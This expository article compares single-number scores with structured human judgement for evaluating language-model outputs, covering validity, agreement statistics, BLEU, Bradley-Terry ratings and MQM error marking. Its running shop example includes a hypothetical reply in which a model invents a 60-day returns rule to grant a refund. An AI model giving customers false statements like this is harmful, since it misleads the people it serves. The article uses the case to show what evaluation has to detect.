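# Single scores and structured human judgement in evaluating language-model outputs

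## What is measured, who judges it and what comes out

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes replies to what a person types. Organisations that use such models to answer customers need to know whether a reply is good enough to send, and whether this month's version of the model is better than last month's. Arithmetic is easy to judge because a sum is right or wrong, but it is much harder to judge whether a reply is useful or clear, or whether it serves the purpose of a policy the model is meant to apply.

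A common approach is to use a scalar score, a single number that stands for the quality of one output or of a whole system. People disagree about whether one number can capture a quality like usefulness, and about whether a program can do the judging or a human must. Discussions often treat these as one question, although answering one doesn't settle the other.

### A refund request on day 34

For example, a shop might use a language model to answer customers' emails. Its policy allows returns within 30 days of purchase, and the stated reason is that every customer should have a month with the product. One customer's parcel arrives eight days late, and she emails to ask for a refund 34 days after purchase. She is four days past the limit, but she has had the product for 26 days at most.

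The model might send any of these replies:

- Reply A refuses the refund and quotes the 30-day rule.
- Reply B grants the refund and explains that the shop wants every customer to have a month with the product.
- Reply C grants the refund and tells the customer that the shop has a 60-day returns rule. The shop has no such rule.

Policy intent is the purpose of a written policy, as distinct from its literal wording. In this case the two lead to different answers. Reply A follows the wording, reply B departs from it to serve the intent, and reply C uses a false statement to reach the same outcome as reply B. All three could be polite, grammatical and equally long.

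### Who judges and what comes out

Researchers usually sort evaluation methods by who does the judging. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a review of 3,334 papers on text generation, distinguishes automatic metrics, language models prompted to evaluate text, and people who follow a guideline. It also describes the form of some results, with metrics producing a score and language models producing a written evaluation with a rating. But the form of the result is a separate choice. Any of these judges can return either a scalar score or a profile, which is a set of separate scores for each criterion, or named quality, such as clarity.

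For the shop, the combinations could look like this:

| Who judges | One number | A profile |
|---|---|---|
| A program (automated metric) | The share of words that a reply has in common with a reference answer written by staff | Separate yes-or-no labels: grants the refund, mentions a time limit, gives a next step |
| A language model (model judge) | One overall mark from 1 to 10 | One mark each for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the policy |
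| A person | The customer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A trained assessor's separate marks for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the policy |

Published work contains examples of every cell. Exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the expected one, is the simplest case of a program giving one number. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring) and found exact matching in 81.3 per cent of them. A program can also report a profile. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe a classifier that gives each output a separate label for each of several ways of demeaning a social group, such as likening its members to animals or to a disease.

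A human judge, on the other hand, may supply very little. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) list the bare question of which output a person prefers among their criteria, and call it "maximally underspecified". A thumbs-up has the same defect. If the customer clicks it under reply B, the shop cannot tell whether she liked the refund, the explanation or the tone. In structured human evaluation, people judge by fixed criteria, instructions and procedures, and the organisers measure how far the judges agree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) draws on one such set of criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

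Model judges show the same range. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models pick the better of two replies, a verdict that doesn't show why that reply was better. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), models instead answered seven questions about replies to users with signs of psychosis, including whether the reply stigmatised the user and whether it validated a delusion.

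An aggregation rule, such as a weighted average, can turn a profile of several scores into one number, but nobody can recover the profile from that number. Nor does the number show who or what did the judging. A shop that reports a score of 82 out of 100 for its assistant could have used a word-counting program or a panel of trained assessors. The choice between one score and several is therefore separate from the choice between programs and human judges, and evidence against one option in either choice does not settle the other choice.

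### From a word to a measurement

Researchers need to define usefulness before they can score it, but they often skip this step. Howcroft and colleagues examined 165 papers from two decades of work on text generation and found 204 different names for the qualities that human judges had assessed. They judged that these names referred to 71 distinct qualities. The name "fluency" alone covered 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities. Just over half the papers defined none of their criteria.

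In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) propose resolving the confusion by setting aside the details of an experiment and asking what counts as a better system. They compare a study in which eight people booked flights through a dialogue system with one in which 200 people tried out search engines. The experiments look quite different, but in both, a better system lets people finish a task sooner.

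Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain more fully how to turn a concept into a number. They adapt a four-level scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier devised for political science, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy.

**The background concept** is everything people mean by a word, and "usefulness" has many meanings. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) notes that the closely related word "helpfulness" has no standard definition. In education it can mean finding the right way for a particular student to learn, while for a general assistant it can mean a clear attempt to do what the user asked. In the shop, a customer may call a reply useful because she got her money back, while a manager may call it useful because the customer did not write again.

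**The systematized concept** is one explicit definition tied to things people can observe. Howcroft and colleagues define one kind of usefulness as how much an output helps with a particular task or supplies information that somebody needs. That definition is narrower, but it doesn't specify what to look for. Wallach and colleagues want the definition to include a set of indicators, which are variables that record the observable signs, and a statement of how they combine. The shop might decide that a reply is useful to the extent that the customer, after reading it, knows whether she will get a refund, what she must do next and by what date. These are three yes-or-no indicators, and their sum is the usefulness of the reply.

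A staff member could object that this definition doesn't cover whether the reply is true. Wallach and colleagues see such objections as a main benefit of writing the definition down. People who couldn't analyse scoring software can still argue about a definition, even before anyone has built the software.

**The instrument** is whatever turns the definition into scores. It may be a classifier, a set of instructions for human judges or a scoring rule, and it includes any procedure for aggregation. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of replies to people in distress, scores helpfulness from 1 to 5 and describes each point on the scale. A reply earns 3 if its support is relevant but somewhat generic, and 5 if the user would probably know what to do next. The instructions warn judges not to give a high mark merely because a reply is long. The shop could use any of several instruments for its definition.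 Assessors could read each reply and tick the indicators, or a program could search for a date. The shop could also use an outcome measure, which tests what people can do with an output, by showing readers the reply and then asking them what happens next.

**The measurements** are the values somebody gets by applying the instrument to actual replies. Their meaning depends on which replies were measured. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, therefore add further elements to the scheme and state every measurement task in one form: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The shop might measure the average usefulness of a random sample of replies from all of last month's refund requests. If it sampled only disputes over late parcels, it would get a different average, and it could not use either figure in place of the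 other.

In this scheme, the choice between one number and a profile belongs in the definition, which states how the indicators combine. The instrument only carries out that choice. Many evaluations never make the choice explicitly. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument, which leaves it unclear what the scores measure. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2 per cent of the definitions in their review described a composite of several abilities. They recommend measuring the parts separately, but say a combined measure can help where no single measure is adequate.

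### Validity, reliability and correlation

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is said to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements give the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links systematic error to poor validity and random error to poor reliability. An assessor who adds a mark to every long reply makes a systematic error, while one who gives the same reply 2 on Monday and 4 on Friday makes a random error.

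Reliability is the easier of the two to check, especially for a model judge, because anyone can rerun it on the same replies. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds that a model's results must also stay stable across versions of the model, a problem that human panels do not have in the same form.

High reliability does not guarantee validity. A judge that always prefers the first reply will give identical verdicts every time. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in two of their 21 models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 for self-consistency, where 1 is perfect. Each pair of replies appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first reply half the time, but the two models' rates differed from 50% by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. Several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were off by less than one point.

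Validity is hard to establish because usefulness has no answer key. Wallach and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of evidence. A measure should look reasonable (face validity) and cover what matters about the concept (content validity). Its scores should resemble those from a trusted measure of the same thing (convergent validity) and differ from those for other things (discriminant validity). If the shop's usefulness scores rise and fall exactly with politeness, they probably measure politeness. The shop could also check whether the scores predict something outside the replies, such as which customers write again (predictive validity), or whether they agree with something it already knows (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the scores. A measure that passes in one setting may fail in another, so it needs to be checked again for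 each new use.

Much of the published evidence for automated judging is convergent, and it usually takes the form of a correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they rise and fall together perfectly, at 0 there is no such pattern, and at −1 one rises as the other falls. Correlation does not measure whether the scores match, so an assessor who marks every reply two points below a colleague has a correlation of 1 with that colleague, although they never give the same mark. Chehbouni and colleagues also point out that a high correlation with human ratings shows validity only if the human ratings are themselves valid.

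### Agreement beyond chance

When judges give verdicts such as pass and fail, the obvious statistic is the share of cases on which they agree. It flatters them, because two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the replies. Kappa, which dates from a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

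A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two judges might each pass 90 per cent of 200 outputs and agree on 85 per cent of them. If their verdicts were independent, both would be expected to pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the outputs and both to fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 82 per cent, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Each judge failed 20 outputs, but only five of those were the same, so they agreed little on which outputs should fail. If each judge had passed half the outputs, the same 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

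Some researchers think this penalty is too harsh when one verdict dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa because nearly every verdict on a criterion in safety tests may be "no". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because the paper's test sets are lopsided, and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, that make different assumptions about chance. For the two judges above, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is about 0.82. All these figures describe the same 200 pairs of verdicts, so an agreement statistic means little unless the reader also knows how often each judge said pass.

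Norman and colleagues report that a model judge had a raw agreement with people of 85 per cent on MT-Bench, a set of paired replies with human verdicts, but a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, which can hardly explain all of it. The two figures together imply a chance agreement of 71 per cent, but they describe the human verdicts as evenly split between "first", "second" and "tie", which would give about a third. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and this probably accounts for much of the difference.

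Kappa can also vary a good deal within one evaluation. In the study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, the overall kappa between a model judge and the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, it ranged from 0.34 for Kimi on one of the seven to 1.00 for Gemini on another.

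## The case for a single number

Suppose the shop runs two versions of its assistant on the same sample of refund emails, and trained assessors mark the replies out of 10. Version 1 averages 8 for clarity and 6 for fidelity to the policy. Version 2 averages 6 for clarity and 7 for fidelity. The shop now has a profile of each version, but it can use only one of them with customers. People who favour a single number base their argument on the need to make that choice.

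### A choice already ranks the options

If the manager picks version 2, she gives up two points of clarity for one point of fidelity. To reach the same decision by adding up weighted marks, she would have to give fidelity more than twice the weight of clarity, because 6c + 7f exceeds 8c + 6f only when the weight on fidelity (f) is more than twice the weight on clarity (c). Advocates of a single number argue that she has used weights even if she never thought about them, and that the shop should write them down so that colleagues can dispute them and apply the same ones next month.

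The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes how a single score helped settle a public dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would be more likely to stop a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side argued for or against particular bullets and called on ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the experts rate each bullet for stopping effectiveness, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet that was more effective than the one in use and less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

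Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet when compared on effectiveness and harm. The separate ratings were therefore enough to rule out the rest, and any set of weights would have led to one of the eight.

We can also infer little about the weights from a single decision. The manager's choice is consistent with a fidelity weight three times the clarity weight, or thirty times. She may not have traded one against the other at all, but followed a rule such as never shipping a version that invents policies. Under a weighted average, enough clarity could make up for an invented policy, which would break that rule. The argument also assumes that the criteria can sensibly be merged, which is true only under certain conditions. Nor is it a reason for the shop to discard the separate marks, since whoever improves version 2 needs to know that its weakness is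 clarity.

### Formulas against expert judgement

The manager could accept all this and still prefer to look over the marks and use experience to rank the versions. Psychologists have compared that method with formulas for about a century. They call the expert's informal judgement "clinical" and the formula "mechanical" or "actuarial".

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they know of between human judgement and a mechanical rule, which dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 equally weighted factors, such as age and type of offence, were for or against each man's success. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. When the psychiatrists predicted success,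 they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. They also left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

Those percentages come from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, in passages Pollock transcribed in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better, and Grove and Meehl later counted the exception as a tie. In one study especially relevant to evaluation by criteria, skilled readers of social-work interviews rated several specific features of each case, and a crude formula that combined their ratings correlated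 at 0.52 with the clients' progress in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly, their predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared experts with formulas. As Grove and Meehl explain, each study tested both on the same people, and the experts always had at least as much information as the formula. The researchers counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter, such as hit rates of 60 per cent and 50 per cent. They found that 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed rough equality and 8 favoured the expert. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. The experts' training and experience made little difference.

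Studies of hiring and admissions show a similar pattern. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies. Predictions made by formula correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' overall judgements. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. For other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree, they were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

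A formula can predict well without carefully tuned weights. In Dawes's equal-weight method, an analyst puts every variable on a common scale, reverses any for which a lower value is better, and adds them up. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcome in his five examples. The last column uses weights fitted to one set of cases and tested on others.

| What was predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
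|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, although the 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students in that example. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four cases where both figures are available. Dawes explains that weights matter less than people expect, provided that each variable points in the right direction. If X and Y are unrelated and equally spread out, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Human judges also lose accuracy by weighting the same evidence differently from one case to the next. Kuncel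 and colleagues note that a formula fitted to a judge's past decisions consistently predicts better than the judge does.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts these results but thinks the comparison favours formulas almost by definition. It requires a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and it scores predictions by their average success. Everyone with the same recorded data must then get the same prediction, and the best prediction for each group depends only on how often the outcome occurred in that group. A formula that estimates those rates will naturally do best. An expert who spots one unusual case barely improves their average score, although the difference may matter a great deal to that person.

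Newer evidence from medicine is also less one-sided. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with formulas for predicting patients' outcomes. Of 124 comparisons of how well each method separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the formula and 35 favoured the doctors. The formulas gave more accurate probabilities, but only four studies compared the two on this. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias, so the result weakens the general claim that formulas predict better than doctors but does not establish that doctors predict better.

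The main difficulty for the shop is that all these studies had an outcome to check against, such as a grade or a parole violation. The shop has no such outcome for usefulness unless it creates a measure. Dawes recommends equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, but his evidence cannot show that they work in those cases.

The studies also leave a large role for people. In one that Dawes cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. By analogy, the shop should have assessors mark clarity and fidelity separately and let a formula combine the marks. The research supports combining the marks into a single number, but it does not show that a program can assess the replies.

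### A cheap number and its history

A program that could read the replies would save a great deal of money. It could score every reply overnight and rescore them next year by the same rule. A single number also makes it easy to test whether a difference could be luck. Suppose the shop scores both versions of its assistant on 400 emails and subtracts one score from the other for each email. If the average difference is 0.3 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2 ÷ √400 = 0.1, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. The shop can conclude that one version scores higher. With three separate criteria it would need three tests, each with its own chance of a false alarm, and one version might score higher on some criteria and lower on others.

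Machine translation shows what researchers gained and lost by relying on such a number. Human evaluation of a translation system could take months. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, which compares a system's output with a reference translation written by a person. The simplified version below compares single words and pairs of words. The reference is "the refund is not due today" and the candidate is "the refund is due today".

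1. Count the candidate's words that also appear in the reference. All five do, so the unigram precision is 5/5. A word earns credit only as often as it appears in the reference, so a candidate cannot score well by repeating "the".
2. Count the matching pairs of neighbouring words. "The refund", "refund is" and "due today" match but "is due" does not, so the bigram precision is 3/4.
3. Multiply the two precisions and take the square root, which gives about 0.87.
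4. Apply a brevity penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference. With five words against six, the penalty is e^(1 − 6/5), or about 0.82.
5. Multiply the last two results. The score is about 0.71.

The candidate scores 0.71 out of 1, although it tells the customer the opposite of the truth. "Nobody has to pay it back today" means much the same as the reference but scores 0 because the two have no word pairs in common.

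BLEU was designed to score whole sets of texts rather than single sentences. The standard version uses runs of up to four words and pools the counts over the whole set, in the expectation that errors on individual sentences will average out. In the original test, on three translation programs and two human translators, the scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges, though that figure rests on only five data points.

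Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, later examined 284 correlations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for diagnostic checks on translation systems, its original purpose, but not for judging individual texts, evaluating other kinds of generated text or testing scientific hypotheses. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that a few unusually bad systems could inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. Almost any metric will score a good system above a terrible one, but developers usually need to choose between two good ones.

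In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues compared metrics with 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. They found that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy. They recommended COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the source text, the candidate translation and the reference translation. Learned metrics like COMET took over much of BLEU's role, and some came closer to professional translators' judgements than crowd workers did. The field still used a single number, but that number was now a prediction of human ratings rather than a count of shared words.

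### From votes to ratings

Customers' questions often have no reference answer because they can have many good replies. Developers can instead show people two replies and ask which is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, made this method popular for language models. Visitors type a request, read replies from two models whose names they cannot see, and vote.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such votes into a rating for each model. On the scale that most rankings use, it assumes that:

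probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If two models have equal ratings, each has a probability of one half of winning a vote. With a 100-point lead, the higher-rated model's probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64 per cent. In practice, a program works backwards from the recorded votes to find the ratings that make them most probable. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B and there are no other models, the best estimate is a lead of 100 points for A. With many models, the program fits all the ratings together, so it can compare two models that were never paired, as long as votes involving other models connect them. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between ratings.

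A rating of this kind is useful because it rests on human judgements, uses every vote and comes with a margin of error. But it averages over different kinds of request. Suppose half the votes concern refunds and half concern product advice, and A wins 90 per cent of the refund votes and 38 per cent of the product-advice votes. Its overall rate is 64 per cent, the same as that of a model that wins 64 per cent on every topic. If only a tenth of the shop's emails concern refunds and the rest concern product advice, A would win about 43 per cent of the votes on the shop's emails, and its 100-point lead would become a deficit of nearly 50.

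A single scale also cannot represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60 per cent of the votes, the rating model gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split in every pairing. A vote, like a thumbs-up, does not record the voter's reason. Developers can also game public rankings.

### One factor across many benchmarks

A rating that averages over topics loses little information if the best model on one topic is usually the best on the others. Benchmark scores suggest that this is broadly true. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of publicly available models. The first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, explained nearly 80 per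 cent of it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, built a single scale on this pattern. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with one equation:

score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The equation closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. The researchers set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the equation gives them WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 per cent.

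Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, but they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, their equation explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The researchers treat this contrast as weak evidence that the companies were training for different strengths.

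Another analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), found one large component and a second that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, but bad at vision. Epoch AI now publishes its scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fits to 59 benchmarks and reports for 264 models. To support the index, it cites a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

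Part of that agreement reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover a long period with little data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The same caution applies to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which reports strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The shop will be choosing among current models, whose general scores are much closer together. In the 2025 fit by Ho and colleagues, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, compared with a gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When scores are that close, the best model for a given job can easily depend on each model's particular strengths.

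More importantly, the general factor describes the abilities of models, not the quality of single outputs. Each figure in these analyses is a model's score over a whole benchmark. The correlations show that models that do well on mathematics also tend to do well on programming, but not that a clear reply from one model is also likely to be faithful to a policy. The shop could reasonably use the index to draw up a shortlist of models, but not to compare the three replies to the customer on day 34, because a single model could have written all three and its index value would be the same for each.

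## The case for structured human judgement

Advocates of structured human evaluation want a person to read the three replies to the customer on day 34 and judge which is best, because the judgement depends on what the policy is for and what the customer needs to know. But a mark out of 10 or a thumbs-up doesn't show the reason for it, so they also want a procedure that specifies what assessors should look for, what they should write down and when they should give an overall mark.

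### Marking errors one by one

Machine translation has a well-documented procedure of this kind, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It is a catalogue of translation errors with rules for recording them, developed in two European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for general use at Google. They reasoned that anyone who scores a translation is already reacting to its faults, so annotators should list the faults and derive the score from the list.

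An MQM annotator works through a document one segment at a time, usually a sentence or a few sentences. For each error, the annotator highlights the words and chooses a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor error is one the reader would notice without being misled. A neutral level covers matters of taste and carries no penalty.

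Each major error adds 5 points and each minor error adds 1, except minor punctuation errors, which add 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, which is also the worst possible score because annotators mark at most five errors per segment.

Suppose the shop translates its emails from German. The original tells the customer that the shop has approved her refund and that she will receive the money within ten days. The translation reads, "We have approved your refund . You will recieve the money inside ten hours."

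| Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hours" (the original has "days") | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "inside" (for "within") | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| "recieve" | Fluency: spelling | Minor | 1 |
| The space before the first full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 7.1, where 0 is perfect. Several annotators do this independently, and the average of their totals is the segment's score. A system's score is the average over all its segments.

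### How MQM changed the rankings

Freitag and colleagues tried the method on translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. They took ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. Human translators had produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones. For each language pair, six professional translators applied MQM, with three of them rating each segment.

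The researchers compared the results with three other evaluations. In the competition's own evaluation, raters scored each segment from 0 to 100. They were crowd workers for Chinese-English and a mix of researchers and translators for English-German. The other two evaluations used overall ratings on a seven-point scale, one with crowd workers and the other with a separate group of professionals. The table shows where six of the ten English-German entries came in each ranking.

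| Entry | Competition | Crowd, seven-point | Professionals, seven-point | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation (machine) | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Human P came last in the competition and third under MQM. Its translators had paraphrased an existing translation as heavily as they could, and the researchers suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. For Chinese-English, the competition rated only one of the two human translations, which came ninth out of nine. Under MQM it came second out of ten, behind the other human translation.

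Most of the automated metrics in the study agreed with MQM's ranking of the machine systems better than the competition's human raters did. A hurried human rating can therefore be a worse guide to quality than an automated metric. But the metrics did badly once the researchers added human translations, because they didn't rank these above the machine translations, even though they were better. The metrics' average rank correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English-German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese-English.

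The study treats MQM as the standard, so it cannot show independently that MQM's rankings are right. It also leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement came from marking errors, because professionals who gave only overall ratings produced almost the same rankings as MQM, with one pair of neighbours swapped for English-German and one tie for Chinese-English. Much of the difference from the competition's results may therefore come from hiring professionals. On individual segments the two methods agreed much less, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues thought the simpler ratings were good enough for a competition, but expected developers to need MQM to compare systems of nearly equal quality.

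### A number that comes apart

Like BLEU, MQM produces a single score, but anyone can trace an MQM score back to the errors behind it. OPPO's score of 2.25 consists of 0.62 penalty points for fluency and 1.63 for accuracy. eTranslation has fewer points for fluency (0.56) but more for accuracy (1.78), so its total is higher and it ranks below OPPO. A publisher who cared about style might count fluency errors four times as heavily. OPPO would then score 4.11 and eTranslation 4.02, reversing their order. The publisher could recalculate these scores without having anyone reread the translations.

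The record also shows developers what to fix. Mistranslated words and phrases accounted for most of the major errors in both language pairs. In English-German, the human translators lost more points than the machines only for adding things that were not in the original.

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for a major error by resampling their data. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and checked how stable the ranking of systems was under each. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. They did not measure whether a misleading error harms a reader five times as much as a clumsy phrase.

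The general MQM guidelines recommend weights of 10 for a major error and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. The shop knows how customers will use its emails, so it could treat an invented returns rule as critical and weight it by the harm such a mistake does.

The shop would also need its own list of error categories. Reply A, which refuses the refund and quotes the 30-day rule, contains no false statements or awkward phrases, so an annotator using a list designed for translation would give it a perfect score of 0. The annotator would penalize it only if the list had a category for decisions that defeat the purpose of the policy.

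### The cost of careful reading

Marking every error takes time and trained people. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a team would need 951 segment ratings per system for English-German, and 3,720 for Chinese-English, to come close to the ranking from their full data (a rank correlation of 0.9). Many researchers do no human evaluation. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), which introduces software for running such evaluations, found that 55 of 82 papers on translation models from major 2025 conferences reported none.

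Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a lighter procedure in which annotators highlight each error and label it major or minor, without categorising it. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, with their highlights still in view. The researchers compared this procedure with a new round of MQM on 13 sets of English-German translations. They also mixed in some segments in which they had replaced part of the translation with random words.

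| | MQM | Error Span Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Correlation between two groups of annotators | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with the same annotators' scores two months later | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Original segment scored above its damaged copy | 78% | 86% |
| Annotator highlighted the planted error | 76% | 56% |

The MQM annotators earned twice the hourly wage of those using the new method, so labour for each segment cost roughly a third as much under the new method. The agreement figures are weaker evidence for the new method than they appear in the table. Measured by rank correlation, MQM annotators were more consistent with their own earlier scores (0.21 against 0.15). The MQM figure for agreement between two groups also compares the new MQM annotators with those from an earlier evaluation, who had used different software.

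The two groups of MQM annotators differed greatly in strictness. The earlier group marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new group marked 0.53, so following the same procedure does not by itself make people equally strict. Even so, the new MQM scores and the Error Span Annotation scores each put about 95 per cent of system pairs in the same order as the earlier MQM scores did.

Kocmi and colleagues also used the MQM weights to calculate scores from the highlighted errors, and compared these with the annotators' own overall marks. The overall marks agreed better with the earlier MQM scores, clearly in one round (0.23 against 0.17) and slightly in the other (0.25 against 0.24). Formulas usually do better than experts in research comparing the two, but this formula had a known weakness. It adds up errors without adjusting for length, so a long segment gets a worse score than a short one of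 the same quality. It also penalises a single mistake twice if it affects two separate words.

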